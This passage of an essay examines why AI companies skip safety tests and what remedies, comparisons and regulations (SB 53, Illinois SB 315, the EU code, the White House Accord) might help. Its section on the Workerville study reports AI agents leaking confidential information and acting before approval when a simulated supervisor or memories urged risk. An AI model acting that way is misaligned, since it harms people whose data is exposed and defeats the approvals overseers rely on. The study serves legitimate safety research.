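Finally, the company should publish what happened, what it will do to fix it, who is responsible for each remedy, and when it will check whether each one worked. It should publish the result of each check, even if the remedy failed. It can leave out details that would help an attacker and ask an outside evaluator to confirm that it left out nothing else. Publishing the dates in advance makes it harder to drop the checks quietly once press attention fades.

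### When dismissal, a new rule or training is right

A company should dismiss someone whose conduct shows that it can't trust them in the job. If the head of product falsely told the board that the test was complete, or punished the evaluator who objected, the company should dismiss her, whatever her bonus scheme rewarded. The case for dismissal is also strong if she knowingly broke a rule that her predecessors had followed under the same pressure. While investigators establish what she did, the company can take her off launch decisions without dismissing her.

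A company should be most careful about dismissing the last person who could have prevented the failure. In 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman crossing a road with a bicycle in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they only partly control. The driver's attention had lapsed, but people who only supervise a machine tend to lose concentration, and the designers had relied on her to stay alert. At the invented company, the equivalent might be the engineer who pressed the launch button.

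A new rule helps when the old one left a gap. For example, the framework might require the test "before launch" without saying whether giving an early version to one customer counts as a launch. If the rule was already clear, as it was here, rewriting it doesn't help.

Training is for people who don't know how to do the job, so the company should first find out whether they do by asking the team to run the test with no deadline. If they do it correctly, they had the skill and lacked the time or the authority. If new evaluators can't set up the isolated network or misread the results, they need a course with practice, and the company should then check their work again.

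### Are AI companies especially prone to failure?

Barkett and colleagues believe that AI companies are drifting towards disaster as NASA did before the Challenger accident. They identify four mechanisms. Pressure to release products makes safety work look like an obstacle. Each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safe. The division of work keeps bad news from the people who could act on it. And the companies write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them. They conclude that a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards a catastrophe.

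The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is another example, alongside the shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. The plant's operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so the written procedures no longer described what they did. When a valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators made important decisions without understanding the state of the reactor.

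The paper uses these three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, with the caveat that they can't show how often such drift ends in disaster. It also cites a 33-study review that found the same mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. But the reviewers searched for studies that applied the idea of normalised deviance, so they were likely to find those mechanisms. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to study companies that worked under similar pressure without a disaster.

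Oversight fits the theory least well. Barkett and colleagues say that independent oversight is eroding, but they also call AI governance embryonic, so there was little oversight to erode, and some of it is now growing.

They do propose a way to tell drift from learning. A company that is learning would revise its safety framework when it discovers new dangers, while one that is drifting would make its framework more permissive following competitors' moves. On this test, the clauses about competitors that OpenAI and Anthropic added to their frameworks look like drift, and OpenAI's promise to tighten its rules after the Hugging Face break-in looks like learning. Three revisions are far too few to tell whether the companies are drifting or learning.

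A 2025 essay, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, describes how a company could take a risk that nearly all its staff would reject. In its example, a company must choose between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20 per cent of its market share. If the company cared only about money, the destruction of the world would be no worse for it than bankruptcy. It would take the gamble, because its expected loss would be 10 per cent of its value, compared with roughly 20 per cent from losing the market share. Its employees would reject the gamble because they would also die if the world were destroyed.

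The essay suggests several ways the company could still get its way. It could hire people who sincerely underestimate the danger. If the true risk is 10 per cent and estimates vary widely around it, for example, a company that hires only people who put it below 1 per cent will have honest but badly mistaken staff. It could also split up information so that no team sees the whole danger. And it could replace anyone who refuses, which makes refusing seem pointless unless many people refuse together. A company could do all this without planning to, because successful companies may simply have habits that work this way.

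The essay offers these as possibilities without measuring them. In the comments, an OpenAI employee agreed that selective hiring was "very real", since many people who fear a catastrophe refuse to join. The employee also thought splitting up information mattered little and that most worried colleagues who left had felt sidelined rather than been fired. One employee's impressions can't establish how common each mechanism is, and these came before the three firings of October 2026.

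### How far do shuttles, banks and aircraft compare?

The shuttle programme is a good comparison for how a group gets used to warnings, but a less useful one for how to investigate them. NASA's engineers could take out an O-ring and measure the damage, whereas an AI company may not be able to tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. However, an AI company can put the same model back in the same situation a thousand times, and NASA could not repeat Challenger's last flight. AI companies that run these tests could learn from near misses much faster than NASA could.

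Banks are the better comparison for deliberate misconduct, as when a manager tells customers that a test took place, knowing that it didn't. But Wells Fargo reformed under a regulator that could stop the bank from growing. No American regulator has used a similar power over an AI company, so a remedy that worked at the bank may be weaker without that pressure.

Like AI companies, Boeing tests its own products. Its employees did much of the safety analysis for the FAA, and Barkett and colleagues report that FAA managers overruled their own engineers. But aviation had detailed standards developed over decades of accidents, and a plane crash is obvious. If a criminal uses the untested model to break into a hospital's network, people may never connect the attack with the skipped test.

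Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too new for such lessons, and they cite a precedent from the software industry. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers to keep services running, and give each service an "error budget". For example, a service that should work 99.9 per cent of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up the budget, its developers have to delay new features. Managers can usually overrule this, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

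Before it knows the launch date, an AI company could likewise decide which test results will stop a launch. The comparison is imperfect, as Kroll and colleagues partly acknowledge. Managers have their own reasons to keep to the budget because a broken website loses money within minutes, whereas skipping a safety test usually costs the company nothing.

### Powerful founders and fast growth

All of these remedies depend on the organisation being able to restrain its leader, which some technology companies can't do. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors could hardly remove him against his will. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within a week.

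In a company where one person can overrule every committee, that person's character matters more than the evidence from ordinary companies would suggest. This strengthens the case for the agency theory, although the voting rights that protect a founder are themselves part of the structure. A new reporting line will last only as long as the founder wants. A founder who is serious about reform can make it harder to reverse, for example by giving an outside evaluator a contract with the right to publish. Otherwise, outside rules are probably the only restraint.

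Fast growth is a different threat. The OpenAI employee who commented on the essay wrote that the company had roughly doubled in size every year, and that newcomers from Google or Amazon tended to cluster together and keep their old habits. If a company doubles in size and loses 15 per cent of its existing staff each year, about 43 per cent of the staff one year after a safety failure will have been there when it happened, and about 18 per cent after two years.

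As a company grows, lessons that exist only in people's memories are soon lost. The invented company could set its release software to block a model's launch until the test record is complete. Newcomers would then have to follow the rule even if they had never heard about the failure behind it. Growth can also help a reform, because a company that hires hundreds of people a year can change the makeup of its staff without dismissing anyone.

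### When an AI agent skips the test

At some companies, AI agents already do part of the work that the head of product and her evaluators did. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's simulated workplace affects how safely it behaves. They gave agents 210 office tasks involving things such as secrets, money and approval records. They varied the messages from a simulated supervisor, the messages from other agents, and the agent's stored memories of earlier work. Each could encourage caution, encourage risky shortcuts or be neutral. Six models did every task under 16 combinations of these conditions.

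| Change in conditions | Change in share of tasks with unsafe conduct, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervisor encourages risk instead of caution | +42.7 |
| Other agents encourage risk instead of caution | +39.8 |
| Memories encourage risk instead of caution | +33.5 |
| Cautious agents added under a risky supervisor | −5.8 |
| Cautious supervisor and agents added to risky memories | +14.5 |

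Agents disclosed confidential information in 16.5 per cent of tasks with no bad condition, 60.1 per cent with two and 50.3 per cent with all three, so the effects of the conditions did not simply add up. Luo and colleagues suggest that a further bad influence may add little once the others dominate, but they haven't established why the rate fell. They also can't explain why cautious colleagues made things worse when the memories were bad.

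In this swap test, changing the model and changing its setting both had large effects. Under the risky supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in 74.8 per cent of tasks and Tencent's HY-3 in 21.4 per cent.

*Workerville* is weak evidence about human organisations, and Luo and colleagues decline to apply their findings to them. The risky supervisor told the agent to act before approval, disclose restricted material or carry out dangerous operations, so the result partly measures obedience. Unlike employees, agents don't fear for their jobs or resent their managers. Each model also did each task only once under each combination. Another AI model judged the results, although the researchers checked its judgements against human ones.

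When a company's own AI agent has failed, the company can test possible causes by experiment, which it can't do when a head of product has made a bad decision. Before retraining the model, the company should examine the agent's instructions, the messages it received and its stored memories, then change one of them at a time and run the task again.

### Competition and what outside rules require

Reforms at a single company may fail because of competition. If the invented company waits two weeks and its rival doesn't, the customer may go to the rival. The company can reduce this risk by starting the test two weeks before the promised date, but it would still be late if the test failed and led to three months of extra work.

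Competition also gives employees a reason to accept risks. One reader of the essay on responsible employees observed that staff may support a risky decision because they think a worse company would take over if theirs went bankrupt. The reader found it worrying that people at so many AI companies believe this about their own employer, since they can't all be right. A rule that binds every competitor would weaken this excuse, and several governments have begun writing rules on how AI companies organise themselves.

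| Rule | Status | What it asks of the company | How it might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Clear responsibility for risks, enough resources, a healthy risk culture, incident reports | Someone besides the head of product would have had to answer for the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published safety framework, incident reports, an anonymous internal channel | An evaluator could have reported the skipped test anonymously |
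| Illinois's SB 315 | Law from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | An auditor could have found the earlier half-finished tests |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator, an independent board committee | The committee would have heard from people outside the product team |

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into a sample document for an imaginary developer, with sections on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The template could save a lot of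 work for a company that takes safety seriously, but a less serious company could copy the section on culture without changing how it works, which is the kind of box-ticking that Kroll and colleagues fear.

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), xAI and OpenAI were the only developers publicly known to exceed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI also exceeded the revenue threshold. Because the law covers so few companies, it does little to make competition fairer.

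Large developers in California must let employees whose work concerns catastrophic risks report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law. The protection would cover the invented company's evaluators but probably not a salesman who saw the customer's emails. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights.

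The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements about safety can now lead to civil liability. This makes it riskier for a company to have a safety framework it doesn't follow, but it could also tempt lawyers to make the framework vaguer, as with Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics.

Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its frameworks must also cover internal governance and the risks of models that a company uses internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The rule on internal use would be relevant to a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The audits are the law's main innovation, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they don't begin until January 2028.

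Experts tend to favour such measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI. They especially favoured incident reports, as well as outside audits and risk assessments before release. The survey records opinions from before any of the four rules existed, so it can't show whether the rules work.

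President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Its board committee could be valuable because it hears directly from both the internal team and the outside evaluator and must make sure that the company fixes what they find. But the accord names no common auditor and sets no test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so signatories can choose an undemanding evaluator. Nobody can penalise a company that ignores the accord.

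The two state laws and the accord let each company decide who can waive a test and what earns a bonus. An auditor who read only the invented company's framework would find nothing wrong, because the framework already required the hacking test. To find the problem, she would have to compare the test logs with the launch dates, and then ask why the tests were incomplete only when a customer was waiting.
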